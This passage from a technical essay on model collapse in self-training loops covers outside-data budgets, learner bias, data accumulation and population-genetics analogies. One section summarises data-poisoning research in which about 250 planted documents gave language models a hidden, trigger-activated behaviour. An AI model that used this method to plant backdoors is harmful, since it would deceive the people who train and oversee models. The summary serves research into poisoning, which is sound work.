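The Beta distribution from the previous section describes the item's long-run frequency x. Near zero, its density is proportional to x^(2mp − 1). If 2mp is below 1, the density rises without limit as x approaches zero, so the item spends much of its time almost or entirely absent. This stops at 2mp = 1, when the outside data contains an average of half a copy of the item per generation. For p = 1/10,000, that takes 5,000 outside samples per generation. With larger budgets, the most likely frequency is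 above zero.

The table gives the figures for p = 1/10,000 in a loop that copies faithfully and has tens of millions of inherited samples. The third column is the standard deviation of the item's frequency as a percentage of its true frequency.

| Outside count m | Chance that a batch contains the item | Typical error in its frequency | Time spent below a tenth of its true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
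| 1,000 | 9.5% | 224% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 100% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 71% | 1.8% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 41% | under 0.01% |

With 10,000 outside samples, more than a third of batches lack the item, yet the model almost never comes close to losing it because the inherited samples still contain it. A budget of 1/p is therefore enough to keep an item in a large, faithful loop, but not to keep it at the right frequency. That budget is too small for a learner that needs several examples before it learns anything, or for one that under-produces rare items.

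The budget also matters more in small loops. Under the extinction law of Benati and colleagues, an item with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has less than a 2% chance of disappearing within 1,000 generations from a loop with 20 million inherited samples, even with no outside data. In a loop with 20,000 inherited samples, it has about a two-thirds chance of disappearing within ten generations.

### Aiming the budget at one topic

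To test whether a developer can get more from a fixed budget of real samples, Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and used the samples either all on one topic or evenly across all ten. The loop kept about half of the topic's rare items when he concentrated the samples on it, compared with 7% when he spread them out.

The formula for a single batch roughly accounts for this gap. A 7% chance of arrival corresponds to 0.073 expected copies. Putting the whole budget into one topic multiplies that by ten, to 0.73, which gives a 52% chance. Gilestro concludes that real data protect a capability only when they cover it. For example, a developer who needs a model to remember rare diseases should collect medical records rather than a larger random sample of the web.

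However, concentrating the budget on one topic mostly moves protection away from the others. It protects half of that topic's rare items, which is about 5% of all rare items if the topics are alike. Spreading the same budget across every topic protects 7% of them, because the first copy of an item adds more than the second. A developer who cares equally about every topic therefore gains nothing by concentrating on one.

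This changes if a single copy teaches the model nothing. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of its training data, but it reached about 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. The researchers then discarded a random 44% of the biographies, so each remaining one appeared more often. The model now answered about 40% of questions about the full set correctly, with biographies making up a small enough share of the training data to preserve its general abilities. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies instead of 56%, accuracy fell back to near zero. Keeping fewer biographies can therefore increase the total amount learned, because those that remain appear often enough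 to pass the threshold for learning.

Breadth can matter more when the model has already learned the facts and only needs to review them. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of mixing old data into later training, using about the same number of old tokens. The selection that covered a wider range of facts led to noticeably less forgetting. *When to Review* (2026) proposes choosing individual examples by how likely the model is to forget them, as flashcard programs do for people, because a uniform selection uses part of the budget on examples the model already retains. A developer running a self-training loop could similarly test which rare items the current model is losing and collect outside data about those.

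### Forecasting the loss of a rare class

Running a loop for many generations to see which items it loses takes a lot of compute. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) developed a way to forecast the loss using models trained for one generation each. They count a loop as failed if, after six generations, the model produces the most typical members of a rare class, called its core, at less than half their true frequency.

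The forecast requires the number of real and synthetic examples in each training set, the true frequency of the rare class, and the amount of any noise the developer adds to the synthetic examples. It also requires measurements of how the learner responds to different training sets. The forecast has three steps.

1. Given how often the current model and the source produce rare examples, compute the exact probability of each possible count of rare examples in the next training set.
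2. Train many separate models on sets with different counts, and measure how often each one produces the rare class and its core.
3. Combine the two to get the probability of moving from any count to any other in one generation, apply this six times, and calculate the chance of failure.

The second step uses outputs from a few short pilot runs of the loop, so the method still requires some multi-generation training. On images, it reached an average error of 4.0 percentage points after training about 5,700 models. Interpolating between the results of complete loops gave an error of 6.4 points after training about 18,800.

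Zhang and colleagues first tested the counting step in 2,178 simulated settings, where the forecast risk was off by an average of 0.49 percentage points. Replacing the exact counts with a bell-curve approximation raised the error to 1.85 points. They then made forecasts for ten kinds of generative model trained on two-dimensional data, before running the loops to check those forecasts. For nine of the ten, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 points.

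The exception was DDIM, a deterministic sampler for diffusion models, with an error of 16.4 points. It produced more outliers with each generation, so measurements from single generations did not represent later ones. Stopping the sampler early reduced the outliers and lowered the error to 4.9 points.

The image tests used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rare one. In one experiment, bags made up 20% of the source and each training set held 128 images.

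| Real images per generation | Noise added to synthetic images | Loops that failed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 42% | 35% |
| 72 | no | 9% | 11% |
| 72 | yes | 35% | 35% |
| 112 | yes | 8% | 10% |

Typical bags made up about 10% of the source, so 72 real images contained about seven on average. Even so, one loop in eleven failed without added noise, and more than a third failed with it. Keeping a class near its true frequency takes far more than one expected copy per generation.

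The noisy loops also show that a developer who monitors only the number of images in a rare class can miss its erosion. After six generations with 72 real images each, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their true frequency. Noise had pushed some T-shirts into the bag category while scattering the typical bags.

These tests cover six generations and very small training sets, and the image tests use a single pair of classes, so they do not show how well the method would work for language models. The measurements must also be taken under the same conditions as the loop. With 72 real images, measurements taken without noise led to a forecast that 9% of noisy loops would fail, but 35% did.

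### Learning a rare behaviour from 250 documents

Gilestro argues that the number of examples also determines what a model learns in the first place. His main evidence comes from security research. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents taught models of every size a rare behaviour that appeared only in response to a particular trigger, while 100 were not enough. The largest models saw over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up a much smaller share of their data. In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the finding as applying to simple, low-stakes behaviours.

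Other experiments find that a text's share of the training data does matter. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted the same passages the same number of times into collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models with eight billion parameters memorised the passages less well from the larger collection. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on data that was 20% biographies. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times but recalled almost none. They attribute this to limited capacity, because a small model reduces its overall error more by learning common patterns in web text than by storing rare facts.

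Accounting for model size may reconcile much of this evidence. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues found that the frequency at which a model begins to learn a fact falls roughly as M^(−1.15), where M is its number of parameters. Souly and colleagues mostly gave larger models proportionally more text. The number of copies needed is the required frequency times the amount of text, so it would change as M^(−1.15) × M, or M^(−0.15). It would fall by only 37% between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. We would therefore expect a nearly constant count if the required frequency falls this way as models grow.

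This cannot be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary text fourfold for their two smaller model sizes, and the planted documents stayed about equally effective. A trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text may face less competition than a biography does.

The resemblance to migration is therefore only an analogy. A constant count is enough in a self-training loop because larger inherited samples weaken drift. A single training run has no drift between generations, so a constant count there must have some other cause. The migration formula also has no threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents, because even one copy has an effect. Both cases do share the formula 1 − e^(−mp), which gives the chance that a random sample contains a rare item but not the chance that a model learns it.

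A model also needs to keep seeing the items it has learned in order to retain them. Further training on clean data weakened the planted behaviour in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and Wei and colleagues found that a model forgot passages it had seen only in the first quarter of training.

### Replay rates in continual learning

Gilestro's other example is continual learning, in which developers train an existing model on new data while trying to preserve its old abilities. A common method is replay, which mixes some old data into the new. He notes that recommended replay rates range from 1% to 25%, but argues that they are consistent once converted into examples per training step.

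The 1% and 25% rates are closer than they appear because they are percentages of different things. Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, taught new tasks to a model that had already learned 50. Their 1% was 1% of the old data, or 1,000 examples from each old task. That makes 50,000 old examples, a third of the mixture if the new task has 100,000. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) defines the rate as a share of each training batch, so 25% of its 1,104-sequence batches is 276 old sequences per step. As shares of the training mixture, the two rates are a third and a quarter, so their apparent disagreement is not evidence that the number of old examples matters more than their share.

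Not all replay rates converge this way. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found that making old data 1% of the fine-tuning mixture prevented forgetting.

Forgetting also has a different cause from drift. It happens when new training overwrites what the model knew. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that learned four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting. Replaying examples the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting. In a self-training loop, such examples would count as inherited samples, and they could not bring back anything the model had already lost. A replay rate that prevents forgetting is therefore a poor guide to how much outside data a loop needs.

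## When a count is not enough: biased learners and the outside share they need

A few outside samples per generation can offset sampling noise, but they may be too few to offset learner bias. Gilestro looked for this bias by running several kinds of network and an exact copier through the same loop. The two sequence generators smoothed the data, giving some probability to unseen items. An image autoencoder, which compresses pictures and draws new ones from the compressed form, sharpened the data by concentrating on its most common outputs. It started with thirty kinds of handwritten digit, but after fifteen generations of training on its own drawings, it produced a single blurred shape.

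Gilestro could reproduce both errors by adding one step to exact copying. For smoothing, he moved a fixed fraction of the probability to a preset distribution in every generation. For sharpening, he raised each frequency to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes common outputs more common, and one above 1 makes the frequencies more even. Smoothing weakens as the model approaches the preset distribution, but sharpening reinforces itself because an output that has gained an advantage gains more in the next generation.

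### Migration against selection

Population geneticists call this kind of contest migration-selection balance. In a simple example, dark mice on an island of dark rock leave 10% more offspring than pale ones. In each generation, a fraction r of the island's mice are new arrivals from a mainland where every mouse is pale. For simplicity, we assume each mouse carries only one copy of the gene for colour.

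While dark mice are rare, selection multiplies their frequency by 1.1 and migration multiplies it by 1 − r. They spread only if the product is above 1, so r must be below 1/11, or 9.1%. For an advantage of b instead of 10%, the limit is b/(1 + b). Below that limit, dark mice settle at a frequency of

1 − r(1 + b)/b

With b = 0.1, this is 89% when migrants make up 1% of each generation and 45% when they make up 5%.

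This calculation does not use the size of the population. A rate of 5% means 50 migrants per generation for 1,000 mice and 50,000 for a million. One migrant per generation would prevent drift from permanently eliminating the pale variant on either island, but about 99% or more of the mice would be dark.

Biologists often treat such migration as a threat because it can swamp a useful local adaptation. In a self-training loop, the dark variant corresponds to a habit that the learner favours and the outside data lacks, so the developer wants the outside data to swamp it.

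### A simple model of a biased loop

The same arithmetic gives a rough illustration of how bias behaves in a self-training loop. Let d be the gap between the model's frequency for some output and the source's. Suppose the learner's bias multiplies the gap by 1 + b in each generation. Outside data have no gap, so mixing in a share r of them multiplies it by 1 − r:

d_{t+1} = (1 − r)(1 + b) · d_t

The gap shrinks only if the outside share r is above b/(1 + b). For b = 0.1, r must exceed 9.1%, whatever n is. Since r/(1 − r) equals m/n, this is the same as requiring m > b · n, or more than one outside sample for every 1/b inherited ones.

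| Bias b | Outside share needed | Outside count if n = 200 | Outside count if n = 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 20 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 2,000,000 |

If copying is unbiased, ten outside samples per generation keep 95% of the source's diversity in both loops. They can also counteract a bias of up to 5% in the smaller loop, but only up to 0.0005% in the larger one. Adding inherited samples weakens both the noise and the pull of a fixed number of outside samples, but not the bias. A fixed number of outside samples can therefore offset noise as the loop grows, but offsetting bias requires a fixed share.

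A short loop may not need either. Without outside data, a bias of 0.1 takes about 24 generations to enlarge a gap tenfold, and a bias of 0.01 takes about 231.

When a learner sharpens by sampling at temperature T and the source makes several answers equally common, one generation multiplies a small gap between them by 1/T. So b = 1/T, and the outside share must exceed 1 − T, which is 10% at T = 0.9 and 30% at T = 0.7.

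Exceeding this threshold keeps small gaps from growing, but it does not make the model accurate. Suppose the source gives one of two answers 60% of the time, and the developer samples at T = 0.9. With unlimited samples, the loop settles as follows.

| Outside share r | How often the model gives the more common answer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 61% |

Some biases add a similar amount to the gap in every generation instead of multiplying it. If the learner adds c each time, the gap settles at c(1 − r)/r, which is 9c at an outside share of 10% and 99c at 1%. Any constant share above zero keeps the gap bounded, so there is no threshold. A fixed count of outside data does not keep it bounded, because the share falls towards zero as n grows. Gilestro's recurrent network, one of the two that smoothed, fits this pattern. Its distance from the source kept falling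 as he raised the outside share to 40%, whereas the exact copier's diversity levelled off once the share reached a few per cent.

### When any constant share keeps the error bounded

Diffusion models give a precise example of a bias without a threshold. They generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The last steps are numerically unstable, so developers stop slightly early, which leaves a trace of noise in the output. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) studied what this trace alone would do in a loop. They assumed training was otherwise perfect, with unlimited data, and that each generation learned from a share r of fresh outside data and a share 1 − r of the previous model's output.

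The loop provably converges to a single limiting distribution at any outside share r above zero. This distribution is a mixture of increasingly noisy copies of the source. A fraction r of it has had noise added once, r(1 − r) twice, r(1 − r)² three times, and so on. As r approaches zero, the distribution approaches pure noise.

Khelifa and colleagues also broke the distribution down into mathematical components, from broad features such as its average and spread to fine ones such as separate peaks. If one generation preserves a fraction a of a component, the limiting distribution preserves

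ra / [1 − (1 − r)a]

of it. The table applies this to a component that loses 1% of its strength in each generation and to one that loses 10%.

| Outside share r | Kept if each generation loses 1% | Kept if each generation loses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 8% |
| 10% | 91% | 47% |
| 50% | 98% | 82% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |

About half of a component survives when the outside share equals the fraction of it lost per generation, so the outcome again depends on a balance of rates. Finer features lose more per generation and therefore need a larger outside share. No outside share is large enough to make the limit match the source while the small amount of noise stays the same size.

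Developers can instead reduce the bias itself. Khelifa and colleagues proved that if the leftover noise shrinks towards zero over the generations, a loop with no other errors converges to the source at any constant outside share. But the final steps needed to remove that noise are unstable, which was the reason for stopping early. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the models also lost fine detail, and they lost it fastest when the outside share was small. The researchers attribute this loss to errors in the trained models rather than to early stopping, which adds fine-grained noise instead of removing detail.

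Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, reach a similar result for a wider range of models. They bound the difference between a model's error on its mixed training set and its error on real data. The part of the bound that measures accumulated drift from the source is proportional to

[1 − (1 − r)^i] / r

after i generations. When r is close to zero, this is close to i, so the error bound grows with every generation. With an outside share of 10% it reaches 6.5 after ten generations and never exceeds 10. The same expression results from adding up a constant push that outside data dilute in each generation. It multiplies the error that one generation introduces, which for several kinds of model shrinks as the training set grows. The whole term can therefore approach zero at a constant outside share.

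This guarantee also requires what Fu and colleagues call recursive stability, which means that replacing one example in the original real data has only a small effect on what later generations produce. A model that amplifies small differences can fail this condition, and the threshold may then apply again.

### When errors feed on themselves

Fu and colleagues examined recursive stability for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In their bound, each generation multiplies the effect of replacing one example by (1 − r)B, where B depends on the number of layers and the size of the attention weights. An outside share of 1 − 1/B is enough to keep that effect from growing. If B = 1 + b, this share equals b/(1 + b), the same threshold as in the simple model.

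They describe this share as constant, meaning that it does not rise with the number of generations, but it can be large. For a transformer with six layers, their formula gives a share of 21% if the limit on the weights is 0.01, 90% if it is 0.1 and more than 99.9999% if it is 1. These figures come from a worst-case bound, so an actual transformer may need far less. The setting also differs from ordinary self-training. The transformer labels new examples by following those in its prompt, and its answers become part of the next prompt, without any retraining.

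Temperature is a more familiar source of self-reinforcing error. Developers often sample text at temperatures below 1 to avoid unlikely continuations, and the beam search that Shumailov and colleagues used favours probable text even more strongly. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues studied a loop that samples at a fixed temperature and adds every output to a growing dataset in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024). They proved that if the model fits its data accurately enough, any temperature other than 1, however close, eventually destroys what it learned from the original data. At T = 1, the model can retain some of that information. Above 1, the outputs that remain become equally likely. Below 1, a few outputs typically dominate, and in the limit of perfect fitting almost every starting point leads to a single output.

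Marchi and colleagues write in their abstract that this happens "unless a sufficient amount of external data is introduced at each iteration", but they do not calculate how much is sufficient. They show only that a limited amount does not change the outcome, and their argument treats the outside data as a small disturbance, so it does not apply to a large share. When the answers are equally common, the simple model again gives a threshold of 1 − T. Keeping the old data slows degeneration without changing the threshold. At T = 0.9 and with no outside data, the dataset must grow about 500-fold before a small gap doubles.

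Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, give an explicit condition for models trained by maximum likelihood, the usual method of making the training data as probable as possible. Each generation continues training from the previous model, on a fixed set of real data plus new synthetic data. In the terms used here, the loop is stable if

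(n/m)(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

The symbol α measures how sharply the model's fit worsens as its parameters move away from the best values, and is not a data share. L measures how much this sharpness depends on the data, and ε is the distance between the real data and the best model that the network can represent. If that model is perfect, ε is zero and the condition becomes n/m < 1/2. The loop then needs more than two real samples for each synthetic one, which is an outside share above two thirds. An imperfect network needs a larger share, for example above three quarters if Lε/α is 0.5.

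It would be a mistake to read two thirds as the minimum. The condition is sufficient for stability, and Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. It is also local, which means that it applies only to loops that start close enough to the best model, and it assumes unlimited samples. (The paper's conclusion prints the limit as 1 instead of 1/2, which would lower the required share to one half, but the theorem uses 1/2.)

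The condition can be stricter than necessary. Suppose each generation estimates the average of a bell curve from data that is 80% real. The theorem guarantees that a small error shrinks to at most a third of its size in each generation. It actually shrinks to a fifth, because the new average is 80% the true one and 20% the old estimate. By the same reasoning, the error shrinks at any outside share above zero, including shares the theorem does not cover. The researchers' diffusion model also remained stable on CIFAR-10 with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, although on pictures of faces it was stable only with less than half as much synthetic data as real.

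The theorem does show that stability does not always require new outside data, because the same real examples can be reused in every generation. Bertrand and colleagues also prove that, with finite samples, the model stays within a bounded distance of the best one with high probability, but they do not prove that it converges to it.

### When synthetic data stop larger datasets from helping

A developer may want more than a stable loop and ask for a model as good as one trained on the same amount of real data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, show why this can require almost the whole training set to be real. They study regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from a set of inputs. The real and synthetic examples have the same kind of inputs, but their answers follow slightly different rules. When data are plentiful compared with the number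 of inputs, mixing them adds an error of about

(1 − r)² × mismatch

The mismatch is the average squared difference between the two rules' answers. The model learns a blend of the two rules, so its answers are wrong by a fraction 1 − r of the difference between them, and the error is the square of that.

This extra error can be tiny. If 1% of the data are synthetic, it is one ten-thousandth of the mismatch. But collecting more data in the same proportions does not reduce it, though it does reduce the ordinary error from having too few examples. If the mismatch is as large as the random noise in the real answers, the two errors are equal at about 10,000 examples per input, and beyond that the error from the synthetic data is larger. With a synthetic share of 0.1%, they are equal at a million examples per input. To keep the extra error from becoming the larger one as the dataset grows, the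 synthetic share must fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the dataset's size.

Dohmatob and colleagues found that weighting real and synthetic data differently does not prevent degeneration unless the weights eventually remove nearly all the synthetic data. Larger models often degenerate more, although this trend can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training set exactly.

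However, the theorem covers a single round of training and assumes the mismatch stays the same as the dataset grows. In a self-training loop, the synthetic data come from a model that may improve with more data. If the mismatch shrinks quickly enough, a constant synthetic share need not stop progress.

### The best mixture when new real data keep arriving

Synthetic data can even reduce error when the developer cannot keep old real data, for example because privacy law requires deleting it. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) study loops in which each generation receives a new batch of real data and a batch from the previous model, and the developer chooses how much weight to give each. They find that when the batches are equal in size, the best weight on the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. This value is the same for bell curves,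 for a broad family of regression models and for a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

This number follows from a short calculation. Suppose an estimate from one real batch has a variance of 1. An estimate from the synthetic batch has a variance of 1 + V, where V is the previous model's variance and the 1 comes from new sampling noise. The best way to average two independent estimates is to weight each in inverse proportion to its variance. The real batch's weight and the variance of the average are then both (1 + V)/(2 + V). In the long run this variance must equal V, so V² + V = 1 and V is about 0.618. The loop therefore ends with 38% less variance than a model trained only on the current real batch.

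Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, extend the result to linear regression with more parameters than examples. In their main setting, each generation uses the same inputs with newly collected real answers. For a learner that fits its training data exactly, the part of the long-run error that comes from noise is proportional to

[w² + (1 − w)²] / [w(2 − w)]

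where w is the weight on the real answers.

| Weight on real data | Noise error compared with using only the current real batch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49 times |
| 10% | 4.3 times |
| 33% | the same |
| 62% | 0.62 times |
| 100% | the same |

Any weight on the outside data between one third and 100% does better than discarding the synthetic answers, and the loop remains stable even at 1%. The golden ratio therefore gives the most efficient mixture of two equally large batches, not the minimum amount of outside data. The weighting does not change the part of the error that comes from having too few examples to determine all the parameters.

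The best weight also depends on how many samples each batch contains. With 100 synthetic samples for every real one, the same calculation gives a best weight of 9.5% on the real data, even though they are only 1% of the samples. The long-run error is then about a tenth of what the real batch alone would give, compared with about half if every sample has the same weight. Counting each real sample roughly ten times as heavily as a synthetic one therefore cuts the loop's error to about a fifth. He et al. likewise conclude that unweighted mixing is always worse than the best weighting and can be extremely inefficient when synthetic data dominate. To apply such weights, a developer must be able to tell real data from synthetic, for instance by a watermark.

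Real data matters more when the learner is biased. Garg and colleagues also studied ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates towards zero to make them less sensitive to noise. In a loop, each generation shrinks estimates that the previous one already shrank, just as each diffusion model adds noise to output that is already noisy. In the three main settings they analysed, the best weight on real data was always at least one half.

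These weights are higher than Gilestro's 5% because his figure is the share that keeps a chosen amount of diversity in a small loop, while 62% is the weight that minimises error when the two batches are equal. Gilestro suggests a different reason, that squared error treats every sample equally while he was concerned with which items survive. That cannot explain the difference for diversity, because when a loop's average frequencies match the source, the diversity it lacks is exactly its expected squared error.

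### Why the answers range from almost none to almost all

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, make it possible to compare several of these answers in one loop. Their learner predicts the next word by copying frequencies without bias. Each generation trains on N samples, and each sample comes from the source with probability r and from the previous model otherwise. In the long run, the squared error exceeds that of a model trained on N real samples by a factor of

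1 / [1 − (1 − 1/N)(1 − r)²]

For large N, this is about 1.3 when r is 50%, 5 when r is 10% and 50 when r is 1%.

The fiftyfold error follows from the same mathematics as the rule that a few outside samples are enough, although the two seem to conflict. When r is small, the squared error is close to H*/(2m + 1), where H* is the source's diversity and m is the average number of outside samples per generation. This is exactly the shortfall in diversity that the migration formula predicts. In a loop with a million samples, 10,000 of them from outside, the error is fifty times that of a model trained on a million real samples, so the loop fails the parity test against that model. It passes against a model trained on the 10,000 outside samples alone, because its error is half as large.

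An unbiased loop can also converge. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that its error goes to zero at any constant outside share if the number of samples per generation grows without limit. The share can even fall if the number of samples grows fast enough. For example, if generation t has t² samples and an outside share of 1/t, the share shrinks toward zero while the number of outside samples rises by one each generation.

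This result and strong model collapse differ mainly in what they assume about the synthetic data. Bakshi and Chakraborty's models improve, so their output becomes a better substitute for the source, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues keep the difference between synthetic and real data fixed. The required share therefore depends on both the learner's bias and the criterion.

| Learner or data | Criterion | Outside data needed |
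|---|---|---|
| Copies without bias | Bounded error | A fixed count per generation, at any share |
| Copies without bias | Convergence | A growing count; the share can fall to zero |
| Adds a constant push | Bounded error | Any constant share |
| Multiplies gaps by 1 + b | Bounded error | A share above b/(1 + b) |
| Has a bias that never shrinks | Convergence | No share is enough unless the bias itself shrinks |
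| Synthetic data with a fixed mismatch | Parity with an all-real set of the same size | A share that approaches 100% as the dataset grows |

The two-thirds share from Bertrand and colleagues belongs with the bounded-error rows because it guarantees stability under their assumptions, though a smaller share may be enough. The 62% weight fits none of the rows, since it is the best choice among mixtures that are already stable.

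To start finding out which row applies, a developer can train one new generation entirely on the current model's output, first with a modest sample and then with much larger ones. Sampling noise shrinks as the sample grows, so any difference that remains between the two models' outputs is bias. Repeating the test from a model that has already drifted shows whether the bias stays constant or grows as the model drifts further.

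## Keeping old data while the outside share shrinks

Most of the loops discussed so far discard earlier synthetic data at each generation. Under accumulation, developers keep everything, so the original human data stay in the training set but make up a shrinking share of it. Suppose a loop starts with 1,000 real samples and adds 1,000 samples from the current model each generation. Real data make up 10% of the pool once it holds ten batches and 0.1% once it holds a thousand. If the learner copies without bias, this loop still doesn't degenerate, because the learner's expected squared error rises by about 64% and then levels off.

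### Where the sum of 1/t² comes from

Estimating an average shows why. The first estimate comes from n real samples with variance 1, so its expected squared error is 1/n. Each later batch holds n samples drawn around the current estimate, so the batch's average is that estimate plus new noise with variance 1/n.

When the pool holds t batches, the newest makes up 1/t of it. The older batches already average to the current estimate, so the new estimate is the old one plus 1/t of the fresh noise. This adds 1/t² times 1/n to the squared error, which comes to

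(1/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved this for linear regression. In their loop, each model predicts answers for the same inputs, the loop adds random noise to the predictions, and the next model fits all the answers produced so far. They also describe a second loop that separates the effect of keeping old data from that of having more data. Its training set grows as fast as the accumulated pool, but every sample is freshly drawn from the latest model. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

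| Generation | Replacement | Fresh synthetic set as large as the pool | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.645 |

In the middle column, generation t adds 1/t of the first model's error, and because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, the total error grows without bound. A larger dataset is therefore not enough to contain the error. All the noise in a fresh set is new, whereas an accumulated pool gains noise only from one new batch, whose weight keeps shrinking.

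Accumulation limits the damage from synthetic data, but in this setting the synthetic data do not help. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that a developer who ignored every synthetic batch and kept using the first real one would have a smaller error, by 39% in the long run.

### Accumulation in trained models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared discarding old data with keeping it, using language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. The original data were TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories count as outside data here because no model in the loop wrote them. At each generation, the researchers trained a new model from scratch, either on only the latest synthetic stories or on all the stories so far.

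The error on held-out stories rose under replacement for every model size and sampling temperature, while under accumulation it stayed level or fell. The researchers also trained models on fresh synthetic sets as large as the accumulated pool. These models still degraded, though more slowly than under ordinary replacement, which matches the prediction in the middle column of the table.

They found the same contrast in a diffusion model that generates the shapes of drug molecules. Over eight generations, its error rose under replacement and stayed roughly constant under accumulation.

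Accumulation worked less well for image autoencoders trained on pictures of faces. With replacement, the models eventually produced a single repeated face. Accumulation preserved major differences between faces, but the error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. The formula does not predict the rising error because it includes only sampling noise. Learner bias is a plausible cause, though Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not settle the question. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a different image model, trained on much less data, deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

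The language experiments ran for only a few generations, so they would probably miss a bias that builds up slowly. Marchi and colleagues' result on temperature shows that a bias can eventually ruin an accumulating loop too.

### How general the limit is

Critics doubted that the result would apply beyond linear regression, which is a very simple learner. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, showed that the same limit holds for a large family of statistical models, including logistic regression, which predicts categories. They express the limit as efficiency, the share of the original real data that would give the same accuracy if used alone. When the loop accumulates data, efficiency stays at or above about 61% however many generations pass. Under replacement, it falls to 1/t after t generations.

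Dey and Donoho's proof uses the fact that, with enough data, the errors of many estimators behave like averages of independent contributions, so the calculation for a simple average applies to those estimators too. The proof requires large batches, a model that can represent the truth, an estimator without systematic error, and inputs from a known distribution that does not change. They note that the last layer of a typical language model has the form their theorem covers. But the theorem assumes that layer's input features are fixed, while a real loop would retrain the layers that produce them.

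The number 1.645 also depends on equal batches. Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, give a bound for batches of any size when the learner copies frequencies. If generation t adds n_t samples and brings the pool to N_t, it adds at most n_t/N_t² to the squared error. Working this out for different patterns of growth gives these limits:

| How the pool grows | Long-run limit on the error, relative to the limit for the first batch |
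|---|---|
| Tenfold each generation | 1.1 |
| Doubles each generation | 1.5 |
| By equal batches | 1.645 |
| By batches much smaller than the first | close to 2 |

The limit never exceeds 2, so a developer who keeps all the data can add synthetic batches on any schedule and at worst double it.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study maximum-likelihood fitting more generally. They show that accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero, under conditions similar to the standard ones for proving that the method works on real data. Amin and colleagues note that Barzilai and Shamir's main guarantee requires the sample size to grow with the number of generations. For any fixed sample size, it covers only a limited number of generations. Barzilai and Shamir also prove that some such conditions are necessary, because without them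 a loop can collapse arbitrarily fast even though the original data remain in its training set.

### Drift in a growing population

Population genetics has a close parallel. A population of n gene copies loses 1/n of its expected diversity each generation, so a growing population loses a smaller fraction each time. Whether drift eventually removes all its diversity depends on the sum of these fractions.

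If a population starts with 200 gene copies and doubles every generation, drift removes 1/200 of its diversity in the first generation, then 1/400, then 1/800, and so on. These losses add up to 1%, so the population keeps about 99% of its diversity forever. If it grows by 200 copies every generation instead, the fractions lost add up without limit, so in theory drift will eventually remove all of its diversity. But halving the diversity would take about 10^60 generations.

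An accumulating pool loses diversity even more slowly than a population of the same size. When n new samples bring the pool to N_t, its expected diversity changes by a factor of

1 − n/N_t²

With equal batches, N_t is t · n and the factor is 1 − 1/(n · t²). The pool has only n · t samples, but it drifts like a population of n · t² because old samples stay in it, whereas a biological population normally replaces its members each generation. With batches of 200, the loop keeps about 99.2% of the source's diversity however long it runs. If each new batch replaced the last, the loop would lose half of that diversity in 139 generations.

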